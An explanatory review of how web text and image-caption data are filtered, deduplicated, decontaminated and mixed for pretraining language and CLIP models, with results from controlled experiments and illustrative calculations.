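# Filtering, deduplication and synthetic data in the pretraining of language and vision models: methods and evidence

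## How raw web data becomes a training set

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. In this stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of general text. Models that handle images are pretrained in a similar way on images paired with captions. Developers then adapt the pretrained model to be an assistant or to do a particular job. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) puts the training data of recent open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, at 15 to 40 trillion tokens each.

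Most training text comes from the web, where useful writing is mixed with navigation menus, spam and many duplicates. Developers therefore select, clean, rewrite and add to what they collect, a process called data curation. Researchers disagree on whether strict filtering still helps when computing power is plentiful, and on whether text written by models improves or degrades later models.

### One page on its way to a model

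Training sets built from web data usually start with archives from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a new one roughly every month. The October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. One of them might be a hobbyist's post about pruning apple trees, with a navigation menu above it and forty comments below.

A developer first has to extract the text from the HTML. Common Crawl offers both the raw pages and a ready-made plain-text version. In the June 2026 crawl, the raw pages take up 82.68 tebibytes compressed and the plain text 5.69 (Common Crawl, *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). Many developers instead run their own extractor on the raw pages, which is better at leaving out menus and footers. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained the same model on the output of two such extractors and on the ready-made text. The models scored 24.1 and 24.5 with the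 extractors and 20.7 with the ready-made text, on an index where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect answers.

Next, a small classifier estimates the probability that the post is in English. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), the report on a multilingual dataset, about 40 percent of documents clear a threshold of 0.65, and an English-only pipeline drops the others. The pipeline then applies heuristic filters, which are hand-written rules. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes rules against blocklisted addresses, very short or very long documents, too many symbols, too few letters, heavy repetition and stock spam phrases. The apple post passes these filters, but a page containing only part numbers would be removed.

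Crawlers revisit sites, so the archive may hold a dozen copies of the post, and another site may have reprinted it under a different header. The Allen Institute's pipeline removes exact copies and then near-duplicates (documents with almost the same wording), keeping the most recent version. It also cuts the extra copies of any passage of 500 bytes or more that recurs across the collection, such as a cookie notice.

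A small model called a quality classifier then scores the remaining documents by their similarity to chosen good examples or by a learned rating. In *Olmo 3*, the good examples are chat and instruction data plus plain-language explanations from a Reddit forum. Another classifier assigns each document one of 24 topics. Dividing each topic into 20 quality bands gives 480 buckets, and the developers can choose how much to take from each.

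That decision is called mixing, and it also covers sources other than ordinary web pages. The final *Olmo 3* pretraining mix has 5.93 trillion tokens: 76.1 percent from web pages, 13.6 percent from academic PDFs, 6.9 percent from code, and the remainder from mathematics pages, papers and encyclopedias. Some material appears more than once. The code source had 137 billion tokens but made up 409 billion tokens of the mix, so files were repeated about three times on average, and the best web documents could appear up to seven times. To set the proportions, the developers used proxy runs, which are small training runs that help predict which data will be best for a large one. They trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixes and fitted a regression to the results. Held describes the same approach with just over 1,000 runs.

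The count of web documents in *Olmo 3* falls like this:

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw documents from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion |
| After heuristic and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-duplicates | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

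About one raw document in eighty reaches the model. Other teams use similar pipelines, and *FLUX* (2026) describes the core design of Common Crawl pipelines as "largely homogeneous", but the details and the order of the steps vary. *K2-V2* (2025) lists a step that removes personal information, and *CuraWeb* (2026) removes exact copies early, which alone cuts 184.9 billion raw documents to 41.4 billion. The share that a step removes depends heavily on what ran before it, so percentages from two pipelines are rarely comparable.

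Developers also remove benchmark questions from the training data, a step called decontamination. Benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions used to judge models, and many of those questions are on the web with their answers. A model trained on them may recall an answer it could not have worked out, which would inflate its benchmark score. Developers usually find this text by searching for long word sequences that a training document shares with a test. Held reports that a rule of 13 matching words in a row removed 13.66 billion tokens. Exact matching cannot catch a paraphrased or translated question.

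Leaked answers inflate scores more on some tests than on others. *Olmo 3* compares matched training runs with and without decontamination in midtraining, a shorter stage that follows pretraining and uses 100 billion selected tokens. Scores on some reading and mathematics tests fell substantially without the leaked text. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that had leaked completely, the model did better with the cleaned data. Li and colleagues saw no drop on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, after they removed the overlaps they could find (51.8 percent before, 52.7 after).

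Image data goes through similar steps. In a page's HTML, an image often comes with alt-text, a short description for screen readers and for browsers that cannot load the file. Builders of image-text datasets collect the image addresses and alt-texts, download the files, and drop pairs with tiny images or captions such as "IMG_2041". They then usually compute a CLIP score, which is the similarity between an image and its caption, computed with a pretrained image-text model. A photo of a bare apple tree captioned "apple tree after winter pruning" scores high, while the site's logo captioned "home" scores low and is probably removed. They then remove duplicate images and known test images, much as they do for text.

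### Four ways to change the data

Filtering removes documents or image-text pairs from the pool, which is the full set of raw data a developer selects from. The filter may use a heuristic rule, a quality classifier's score or a CLIP score. A stricter filter keeps less of the pool.

Deduplication removes repeats. The pool contains exact copies, near-duplicates and semantic duplicates, which have the same content in another form, such as a translation.

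Augmentation makes altered copies of existing examples through simple operations, such as cropping an image or masking words. For example, *Olmo 3* hides a middle section in half of its midtraining code files and trains the model to predict that section from the code on either side.

Synthetic data is data produced by a model, called the generator. For rephrased data, the generator rewrites existing documents. The Allen Institute, for example, used the language model Qwen3 to rewrite mathematical web pages into 5.6 billion tokens of cleaner text. For textbook-style data, the generator is given only a topic or an outline.

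### Loss, benchmarks and compute

Validation loss is a model's average prediction error on text held out of training. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it in advance. If the typical probability is 5 percent, the loss is about 3.0. Guessing at random among 50,000 possible tokens would give 10.8. A lower loss is better, and differences of a few hundredths can matter.

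Loss on held-out text changes smoothly, so it can separate two datasets even when the models are small. But the result depends on which text is held out, and a filter that favours encyclopedic prose will tend to look good on held-out encyclopedic prose. Benchmark scores are closer to what users want from a model but noisier, and small models often do no better on MMLU's four-option questions than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Li and colleagues therefore use an average over 22 tasks that give a usable signal early, while *Olmo 3* evaluates its small runs by the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer.

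Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, a standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed budget can thus train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot.

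Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict loss from these quantities. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The A term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the B term is the extra loss from training on finite data. When compute, C = 6ND, is fixed, the N that minimises L grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the D that does so grows as C^(α/(α+β)). The fitted exponents were 0.46 and 0.54, and two other estimation methods put both at about 0.5. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow in roughly equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The rule is named after Chinchilla, the model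 the team built to test it.

For example, a model with 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens, and training it takes 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs. With a hundred times that compute, both the model and the dataset grow tenfold, to 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher, a model four times its size that was trained with about the same compute on far less text.

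The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that it still holds when the original data are re-analyzed, even though the published model sizes are ambiguous by up to 15.2 percent. On other data, *Skaling* (2026) finds that the best ratio falls as compute grows. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) warns that the ratio may differ for another type of model or data mix, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites evidence that better data lowers it. If so, a curation study that uses 20 tokens per parameter for every dataset may favor some datasets over others.

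Developers also exceed the ratio on purpose, because a small model costs less to run and the savings can cover the extra training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports roughly 1,900 training tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 3 8B. Training at such ratios uses up text quickly, which makes each discarded document a greater loss.

### What it means for one dataset to beat another

Much of the disagreement about filtering comes down to what the experimenters held equal.

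Li and colleagues' benchmark compares datasets at equal training compute. At each model size, it uses a fixed training recipe and trains the same model for the same number of tokens on each dataset. Text is rarely scarce in this benchmark. One setting pairs 138 billion training tokens with a pool of 7.85 trillion, so a filter can discard 98 percent of the pool and still leave enough text to train without repeating a document. The benchmark therefore shows which text improves a model more per unit of compute.

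Comparing two datasets drawn from the same finite pool takes into account the disadvantage of discarding text. Training continues long enough to use up the smaller dataset, so its documents are repeated in further epochs (full passes through the training set), while the larger dataset still contains unused documents.

The best result at any compute goes further and lets each dataset have whatever model size and training length suit it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, write this as

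L*(D) = min over M and N of ℓ(𝒜(D, M, N))

where D is now the dataset, M the number of parameters, N the number of training steps, 𝒜 the training procedure and ℓ the loss of the finished model. No one can search every M and N. They increase both until the loss levels off or their compute runs out, so a measured "best" may still be improvable. The datasets in such a test can differ enormously in size: the five filters they apply keep between 2.1 and 50.4 percent of the pool's tokens.

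An invented example shows how the verdict can flip. Say the pool has 100 billion tokens and a filter keeps the best 10 billion.

| Model and training length | Compute (FLOPs) | Loss with filter | Loss without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B parameters, 10B tokens | 6 × 10^19 | 3.00 (1 epoch) | 3.20 (0.1 epoch) |
| 2B parameters, 100B tokens | 1.2 × 10^21 | 2.78 (10 epochs) | 2.81 (1 epoch) |
| 10B parameters, 400B tokens | 2.4 × 10^22 | 2.85 (40 epochs) | 2.62 (4 epochs) |

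At the smallest compute budget, filtering gives a clearly lower loss, because neither model trains on more than 10 billion tokens and the filtered ones are better. At the middle budget, the model has trained on the filtered text ten times and its lead has shrunk to 0.03. At the largest, it has begun to memorise its 10 billion tokens, and its loss on held-out text rises. The lowest loss at any budget is 2.78 with the filter and 2.62 without, so filtering does worse when compute is unlimited. If real losses behave like these, someone with only enough compute for the smallest run should filter, and someone with compute to spare and no more text to find should not.

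### What different studies can show

The most direct evidence comes from controlled training runs, especially ablations, which change one part of a recipe and keep the rest fixed. If the model improves, the change in data is the likely reason. But these runs take a lot of compute. Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments, but they stopped at 7 billion parameters and could not sufficiently check how much results vary between random seeds. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), on another large web collection, reports that most of its experiments were also small.

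Scaling studies repeat a comparison at several sizes and fit a curve to the results. Unlike a single run, they can show that a filter's advantage shrinks or reverses as budgets grow. The curve is a forecast beyond the largest model trained, and such forecasts are rarely checked. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, had only two comparable runs at large scale.

Theoretical work derives results from stated assumptions, and much of it concerns model collapse, the loss of quality or variety when models train on the output of earlier models. A proof can show that a certain way of reusing data leads to collapse, but finding out whether developers reuse data that way requires empirical evidence.

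Researchers can audit the material a filter discards to learn whose writing, or which subjects, it removes. An audit does not involve training a model, so it cannot show whether removing that material makes a model worse.

Developers' reports are the main public evidence on full-size models. They are hard to learn from because so much changes from one model to the next, and few developers can afford to train a large model twice to isolate one choice. *Olmo 3* reports that developing the base model, before any adaptation into an assistant, used over 90 percent of the project's compute. That report is also unusually open. Li and colleagues found at best a coarse description of the training data for the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models.

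## Controlled experiments on text filters

### Hand-written rules

Many web-data pipelines still borrow from two sets of heuristic rules. Google researchers wrote one in 2019 for C4, the web dataset behind their T5 language model. DeepMind wrote the other in 2021 for the web text that trained Gopher. Most of the rules are simple enough to check by hand:

| Rules from | What the pipeline removes |
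|---|---|
| C4 | Pages with less than a 99 percent estimated probability of being English |
| C4 | Lines that do not end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark |
| C4 | Pages with a curly bracket, or with any word from a list of obscene terms |
| Gopher | Documents with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words |
| Gopher | Documents with a mean word length outside 3 to 10 characters |
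| Gopher | Documents with more than one hash sign or ellipsis per ten words |
| Gopher | Documents in which more than 90 percent of lines start with a bullet point |
| Gopher | Documents in which fewer than 80 percent of words contain a letter |

Each rule targets a recognisable kind of junk. A curly bracket usually means program code, and a line without a full stop is often an item in a navigation menu. The punctuation rule would remove the menu from the apple-pruning post, but it would also remove the ingredients from a recipe.

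A full set of filtering rules can remove more than half of the web pages it is applied to. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the tools that website owners use against AI crawlers, ran web pages through two pipelines. Of the pages that passed language identification, C4's pipeline kept 46.8 percent, and the pipeline for FineWeb, a dataset from the company Hugging Face, kept 33.2 percent.

FineWeb's developers tested such rules one at a time. For each variant, according to *The FineWeb Datasets*, they trained a model of just under 2 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens and averaged its accuracy over eight benchmarks. Of C4's individual rules, the punctuation rule gave the largest gain but removed about 30 percent of all tokens. To find a substitute that removed less text, the team compared more than fifty statistics between a better and a worse batch of web text. The three new rules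 they chose remove a document if at most 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation, at least 10 percent of its characters are in repeated lines, or at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together these rules remove about 22 percent of tokens and raise the average score by about one point.

The developers behind *FLUX*, a company's report on its own pipeline, measured both the text lost and the score gained. They trained 530-million-parameter models on 10.6 billion tokens from each of four versions of the same crawl data:

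| Filters | Tokens left after deduplication | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist and language check only | 42.4 billion | 41.76 |
| With standard document rules added | 23.4 billion | 44.24 |
| With more document rules and line cleaning added | 21.0 billion | 44.68 |
| With more line cleaning and no C4 word blocklist | 27.2 billion | 45.45 |

The standard rules discard almost half the text and raise the score by 2.5 points. The last version keeps 3.8 billion more tokens than the standard rules, mainly because it deletes bad lines rather than whole pages. Its lead over the third version is small enough that another random seed might change it.

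Rules written for ordinary prose can fail badly on other text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calculates that Gopher-style rules would remove 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in the model's web pages on science and engineering, code and mathematics. That is about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13 percent of the unique text in the training mix. Formulas and code are full of symbols and short lines, which such rules treat as signs of junk. The model's developers therefore divided their pages by subject and built a separate filter for each.

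### Filtered web pages against hand-picked text

In the early 2020s, many developers doubted that they could train a good model on web pages alone, so they added books, academic papers and encyclopedias. The best-known such collection was The Pile (2020), with about 300 billion tokens. To test whether these additions were necessary, Penedo and colleagues filtered and deduplicated Common Crawl pages without adding hand-picked sources (*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, 2023). Models trained on the resulting dataset outperformed models trained on The Pile. *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023), a survey, puts RefinedWeb at five trillion tokens. Its size mattered as much as the scores because the supply of hand-picked text is limited.

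Li and colleagues later compared RefinedWeb with three other public datasets under one training recipe, using a 6.9-billion-parameter model and 138 billion tokens. RefinedWeb scored 36.9 on their 22-task index. RedPajama and Dolma, which both mix in sources such as Wikipedia, scored 35.3 and 35.0, and C4 scored 34.2. The comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering, because the other three datasets all start from Common Crawl's ready-made plain text, which is itself a disadvantage.

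A cleaner test in the same study changed only the data mix. The researchers replaced a third of each web dataset with hand-picked sources (Wikipedia, books, academic papers, code and Stack Exchange answers) and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models. This raised the scores of the weaker datasets, C4 from 23.7 to 25.9 and RefinedWeb from 25.1 to 26.5, but lowered the score of the team's own, more strictly filtered dataset from 31.1 to 29.5. The study focuses on language understanding, so the result doesn't show that code should be left out of the training data for a model that has to program.

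### From a document to a score

Li and colleagues' dataset did better because of its quality classifier. They trained fastText, a very simple text classifier, to distinguish about 200,000 good examples from an equal number of ordinary web pages that had already passed RefinedWeb's rules. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from high-scoring posts on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The dataset and its filter are usually called DCLM, after the DataComp-LM benchmark.

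fastText ignores almost all sentence structure. In effect, it learns one number for each word and each pair of adjacent words. The number is higher if the word or pair is typical of the good examples and lower if it is typical of ordinary pages. To score a document with n words and pairs, the classifier averages their numbers c and converts the average z into a score s between 0 and 1:

z = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

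s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose, using invented weights, that the apple-pruning post contains 100 words and pairs. Ten of them, such as "the reason" and "this means", are typical of explanations and have the value 6. The other 90 average −4.5. Then z = (10 × 6 − 90 × 4.5) / 100 = −3.45, and s = 0.031. A garden centre's sales page about apple trees has only two explanatory pairs among its 100 words and pairs, so z = −4.29 and s = 0.014. The cut-off for DCLM, which *FLUX* gives as 0.018112, lies between the two scores, so the pipeline keeps the post and drops the sales page.

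Both pages look far more like ordinary web text than like the good examples. This alone does not exclude them, because the filter keeps the highest-scoring documents, about 10 percent of the total.

FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb, selects pages using a rating instead of a set of good examples. Its developers had the large language model Llama 3 70B rate about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding points as a page met more criteria. Rating the whole web this way would cost too much, so they trained a small model to predict the ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3. The small model has 110 million parameters and can take in 512 tokens at a time (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*).

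The two classifiers can disagree about a page. A chatty post on pruning might pass DCLM's filter because it explains things plainly, yet get a 2 from FineWeb-Edu's classifier because it has little to do with schoolwork. They also differ in speed. In a timing test for *FLUX*, fastText took 30 minutes to classify 100 billion tokens, while a 110-million-parameter model of the type used for FineWeb-Edu took 1,290 minutes.

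### What classifiers do for the trained model

Li and colleagues compared seven ways of selecting pages against using the heuristic rules alone. For each, they used the same recipe to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28.8 billion tokens.

| Selection method | Score on the 22-task index |
|---|---|
| Heuristic rules only | 27.5 |
| Keep the 20 percent of pages ranked highest by links from other pages | 26.1 |
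| Remove pages with similar content | 27.1 |
| Classifier that works on text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) | 27.2 |
| Ask a language model whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Keep text to which a small language model assigns high probability | 29.0 |
| Keep text where the small model's top few guesses score highly | 29.2 |
| fastText with instructions and Reddit explanations | 30.2 |

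The filter that used one of the simplest text models performed best, while filtering by links performed worse than adding no extra filter. Score differences of a few tenths may be noise.

The choice of good examples made a larger difference than the type of classifier. With 6.9-billion-parameter models and 138 billion tokens, a fastText classifier that used instructions and Reddit explanations as good examples led to a score of 41.0. The score was 35.7 with Wikipedia, 34.7 with OpenWebText2 (pages that Reddit users had linked to), and 37.5 with a mix of sources like the one used for GPT-3. RefinedWeb, which used no classifier, scored 36.9 at this size. Its pages are not exactly the same, but the comparison suggests that a classifier with badly chosen examples can be useless or harmful.

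Stricter selection also helped, up to a point. Keeping the top 20, 15 and 10 percent of documents gave scores of 38.7, 39.8 and 41.0. Averaged over all 53 benchmark tasks, however, the scores for 15 and 10 percent were nearly the same, at 21.5 and 21.4.

In a longer test, FineWeb-Edu's developers trained models of just under 2 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb or the 8 percent of it that passed the classifier. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that filtering raised accuracy from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU and from 46 to 57 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions. Larger gains are to be expected on these tests than on others because they resemble the educational text that the classifier selects.

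Li and colleagues also compared the two filtered datasets directly, with 7-billion-parameter models:

| Dataset and training length | 22-task index | MMLU (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, 0.14 trillion tokens | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| DCLM, 0.14 trillion tokens | 44.1 | 38.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 0.28 trillion tokens | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| DCLM, 0.28 trillion tokens | 48.9 | 50.8 |

DCLM's lead is large, but the datasets differ in extraction, rules and deduplication as well as in the classifier, and the team that built DCLM ran the test. *FLUX*, which comes from a competitor, reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens scored 31.98 percent on MMLU with DCLM and 29.88 percent with FineWeb, which has no quality classifier. DCLM leads here too, though both scores are close to what guessing would give.

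The same competitor reports a higher score, 32.14 percent, for its own data. Its pipeline keeps a page if either of two fastText classifiers accepts it, so one can recover what the other misses. To train the second classifier, the developers chose web pages that resembled the training questions of nine benchmarks, and then tested their models on the same benchmarks. This makes the scores a poor measure of how the models do on anything else, although it does not leak test questions.

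### Whether the scores measure quality

No one can directly observe how useful a page is for training, so every classifier relies on a proxy. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found that aggressive filtering with a classifier made a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks. A survey, *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), attributes this to a proxy that represented the real goal poorly. A mild filter removes pages that are bad by almost any standard. As the filter gets stricter, it also removes decent pages, and flaws in the proxy determine which ones.

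Gao's result is compatible with the gains Li and colleagues saw at 10 percent, because how strict a filter should be depends on what its classifier has learned. It may also be better to avoid a hard cut-off. The developers of GPT-3 sampled pages at random, favouring high scores, so they kept some low-scoring pages. The team that Held describes fits a sampling weight to each of its topic-and-quality buckets and deliberately keeps some low-quality text, since much of what a model later has to read is messy.

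A high score may also reflect a page's style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz took 100,000 documents from FineWeb and instructed a language model to rewrite each in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. The mean score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6 percent of the documents moved from a score of 2 or below to above the cut-off of 3. Scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers shifted more on average. Some of the higher scores may be justified, since clearer writing may be easier to learn from, but the classifier is supposed to rate educational content, which the rewrites were meant to preserve.

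The same researchers checked the ratings behind the classifier. Human annotators rated 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The researchers had picked the pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

Classifiers can also give nonsense high scores. Some website owners use a program called Iocaine to feed crawlers endless pages of generated junk. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that DCLM's classifier, applied without the pipeline's earlier filters, scored 89.7 percent of this junk above its cut-off. In the full pipeline, none of it would reach the classifier, because the language check removes 93.9 percent and a Gopher rule removes the rest. A classifier that has only seen pages that passed the rules still needs those rules to run first.

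The most detailed criticism comes from Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*. They trained 350-million-parameter models on selections from RedPajama-V2, a 32-trillion-token web collection. They varied the set of good examples and the share of documents kept, always leaving enough text to train without repeats. Stricter selection generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC. It mostly did not make the models better at predicting the good examples, although it should have if filtering worked by finding text like them. As the filter got stricter, loss on the good examples first fell and then rose. With two of the sets, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter.

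The explanation lies in what a classifier learns. If p_good(x) is the probability of a document x among the good examples and p_web(x) its probability in the crawl, the ideal classifier gives the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

This score rises with the ratio p_good(x) / p_web(x), so a document ranks high if it is common among the good examples and rare on the web.

Suppose encyclopedic prose makes up 10 percent of the good examples and 10 percent of the crawl, while step-by-step answers make up 2 percent of the good examples and 0.1 percent of the crawl. The ratio of the share in the good examples to the share in the crawl is 1 for prose and 20 for answers. A strict filter on this ratio keeps the answers and drops the prose, although prose is five times as common among the good examples. A model trained on that selection will predict prose poorly, which raises its average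 loss on the good examples.

To check this account, Nait Saada and colleagues divided one set of good examples into ten groups by classifier score. Stricter filtering lowered the loss on the top group and sharply raised it on the bottom group. The top groups were also the most similar to ARC-Easy questions, so the filter had in effect selected the good examples that happened to suit that benchmark.

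They also compared the classifier with a method designed to reproduce the whole mix of good examples. When the good examples came from OpenOrca, a set of instructions and answers, this method gave a lower loss on them than the classifier did, but worse benchmark accuracy. When the good examples were ARC-Easy questions, it gave both a lower loss and better accuracy.

A further test asked whether classifier scores behave like quality in a stronger sense. Clean text should be easier to learn from. A model trained on it could then predict even messy text better than a model trained on that messy text for the same number of steps. In symbols, with θ for a trained model and L for its loss on a dataset,

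L(θ_clean, messy) ≤ L(θ_messy, messy)

The researchers shuffled the tokens in some documents to create messy text. Training on less shuffled data generally reduced loss on more shuffled data. This pattern did not appear when they ranked real web pages by classifier score. They concluded that the scores track style and subject more than general quality.

The same researchers still defend filtering. They argue that its main value is in removing bad pages at scale, which does not require a sound definition of excellence. As evidence, they used one classifier to select the top 20 percent of the crawl, then trained a second classifier using that selection as its good examples. A model trained directly on the selection reached 50.1 percent accuracy, while a model trained for the same amount on the top 1 percent chosen by the second classifier reached 53.8 percent. Because the good examples were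 themselves filtered web pages, the experiment shows that a stricter two-step filter beat a looser one, but it does not test how filtered pages compare with a large body of carefully edited text.

Another reply is that benchmark accuracy is closer to what users want than loss on a reference set. Li and colleagues add that human judgments of quality helped little in identifying good training text, so a quality score can be useful even if people would dispute it. This reply depends on how well the benchmarks cover what users want. Li and colleagues concede that their models do less well on code and mathematics, which they attribute to their focus on language understanding.

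Leaked test questions could also inflate the gains. In *Gaperon* (2026), Godey and colleagues found that neural quality filters amplify benchmark contamination. This is plausible, since a page that reprints exam questions looks educational. Li and colleagues flagged possible MMLU questions in 0.007 percent of DCLM samples and 0.009 percent of FineWeb-Edu samples, compared with 0.001 percent in Dolma. Their decontamination test showed that leaks of this specific kind do not explain DCLM's MMLU score.

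### Newer ways to choose and clean text

Recent methods try to get more out of large language models' judgments without having to run one on every page. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFILTERING*, avoid training a classifier. They first arrange all documents in a tree, in which each branch contains texts with similar meaning and splits into smaller, more uniform branches. Starting at the root, the algorithm does the following:

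1. Draw N documents at random from the branch and have a language model judge each as good or bad.
2. If nearly all are good, keep the whole branch. If nearly all are bad, discard it.
3. If the sample is mixed, go down to the smaller branches and repeat.

The method saves effort when good and bad pages form separate clusters. If the algorithm ends with K branches, it needs at most 2KN judgments. Let α be the share of good documents at or below which it discards a branch. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of good documents in the discarded text is then no more than

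α + √(ln(1.3K/δ) / N)

With 1,000 final branches, 1,000 documents per sample and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.10. A cut-off of α = 0.2 would then guarantee that at most 30 percent of the discarded text is good, and would require no more than two million judgments, whatever the size of the collection. If good and bad pages are thoroughly mixed, K grows towards the number of documents and the method no longer reduces the number of judgments needed.

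Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 172 billion tokens. Models trained on filtered data had significantly better average results on eight benchmarks than models trained on a random sample from the same datasets, which is a weak baseline. The filtering method also did better than FineWeb-Edu's, but the researchers call that comparison inconclusive because the two methods used judgments from different language models.

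Other new methods treat parts of a page separately instead of keeping or dropping the whole page. *DataOrchestra* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits documents into chunks of up to 1,024 tokens. A 1.7-billion-parameter model labels each chunk to be dropped, left alone or sent to other models for cleaning or rewriting. It is trained to drop only chunks that a larger model rates below 2 out of 5, since many poor chunks can be repaired. Models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters trained on the resulting text scored higher on average across 11 benchmarks than models trained with any single method tested, including the combined rules of C4, Gopher and FineWeb. The training runs were short, at 20 to 30 billion tokens.

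*ReScraper* (2026) describes a single 0.6-billion-parameter model that replaces both the text extractor and the cleaning rules. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on its output performed 3.8 percent better, in relative terms, than one trained on the output of the strongest alternative.

Better curation can also increase the amount of usable text. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes a 6.3-trillion-token dataset, showed that strict filters discard more text than they need to. On MMLU, models trained on the full dataset match those trained on DCLM, and the dataset contains four times as many unique tokens of real text. When 8-billion-parameter models are trained on one trillion tokens, those using its high-quality subset score 5.6 points higher than those using DCLM.

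In *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026), a language model receives a page's raw HTML and a written description of useful training data, then either turns the page into training text or discards it. For a post about pruning apple trees, this could mean leaving out the menu and keeping the one comment that corrects the post. From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, the method produces 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC.

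The tests used models of 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters and measured bits per byte, which is the prediction error in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. This measure allows comparison between models with different tokenizers. For a loss of L per token, in natural logarithms, and an average of b bytes per token, it equals L / (b × ln 2), so a loss of 2.8 at 4.5 bytes per token is 0.90 bits per byte. The generated text lowered bits per byte by up to 12.9 percent compared with the two older datasets, a reduction that would take 0.90 to 0.78.

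A large language model is too slow to filter the whole web, so Liang also trained a cascade of three small models to imitate it: a fastText classifier and two neural networks with 26 and 68 million parameters. The cascade matches the large model's output (keep or drop) on 94.6 percent of pages, and it lowered the best bits per byte by a further 5.3 to 9.1 percent for the two larger models. It produced Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens.

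These results weaken the idea that developers must choose between quality and quantity. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from selecting better pages, because the method also changes how the text is extracted and worded. Part of the gain may come from the larger supply of text, since a dataset with a thirteenth of the tokens runs out much sooner.

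## Controlled experiments on image and image-text filters

Filters for image-text data can check whether the caption matches the picture, a signal that plain text lacks. Most measure the match with a CLIP model, and most experiments test a filter by training a new CLIP model on the pairs it keeps.

### How CLIP learns from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained OpenAI's original CLIP models on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. CLIP has two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the content. Training repeats these steps:

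1. Draw a batch of N pairs. OpenAI used 32,768.
2. Compute an embedding for every image and every caption.
3. Compute the similarity of all N × N combinations of an image and a caption.
4. For each image, convert its similarities to the N captions into probabilities. Do the same for each caption over the N images.
5. Adjust both networks to raise the probabilities of the N original pairings and lower those of all other combinations.

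This is contrastive training. For image i, the loss is

−ln( e^(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j e^(s_ij/τ) )

where s_ij is the similarity between image i and caption j, and τ is a number that starts at about 0.07 and changes during training. The total loss averages this over all images and captions.

The original pairing is the only label, so a mismatched caption is a false label. Suppose a batch has three captions, "apple tree after winter pruning", "garden tools" and "home", and a photo of a bare apple tree has similarities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10 to them. If the photo came with the first caption, the model gives the correct caption a probability of 0.85 and the loss is 0.16. If it came with "home", the caption treated as correct has a probability of 0.05 and the loss is 3.0. Training then pulls the photo towards "home" and pushes it away from the caption that describes it.

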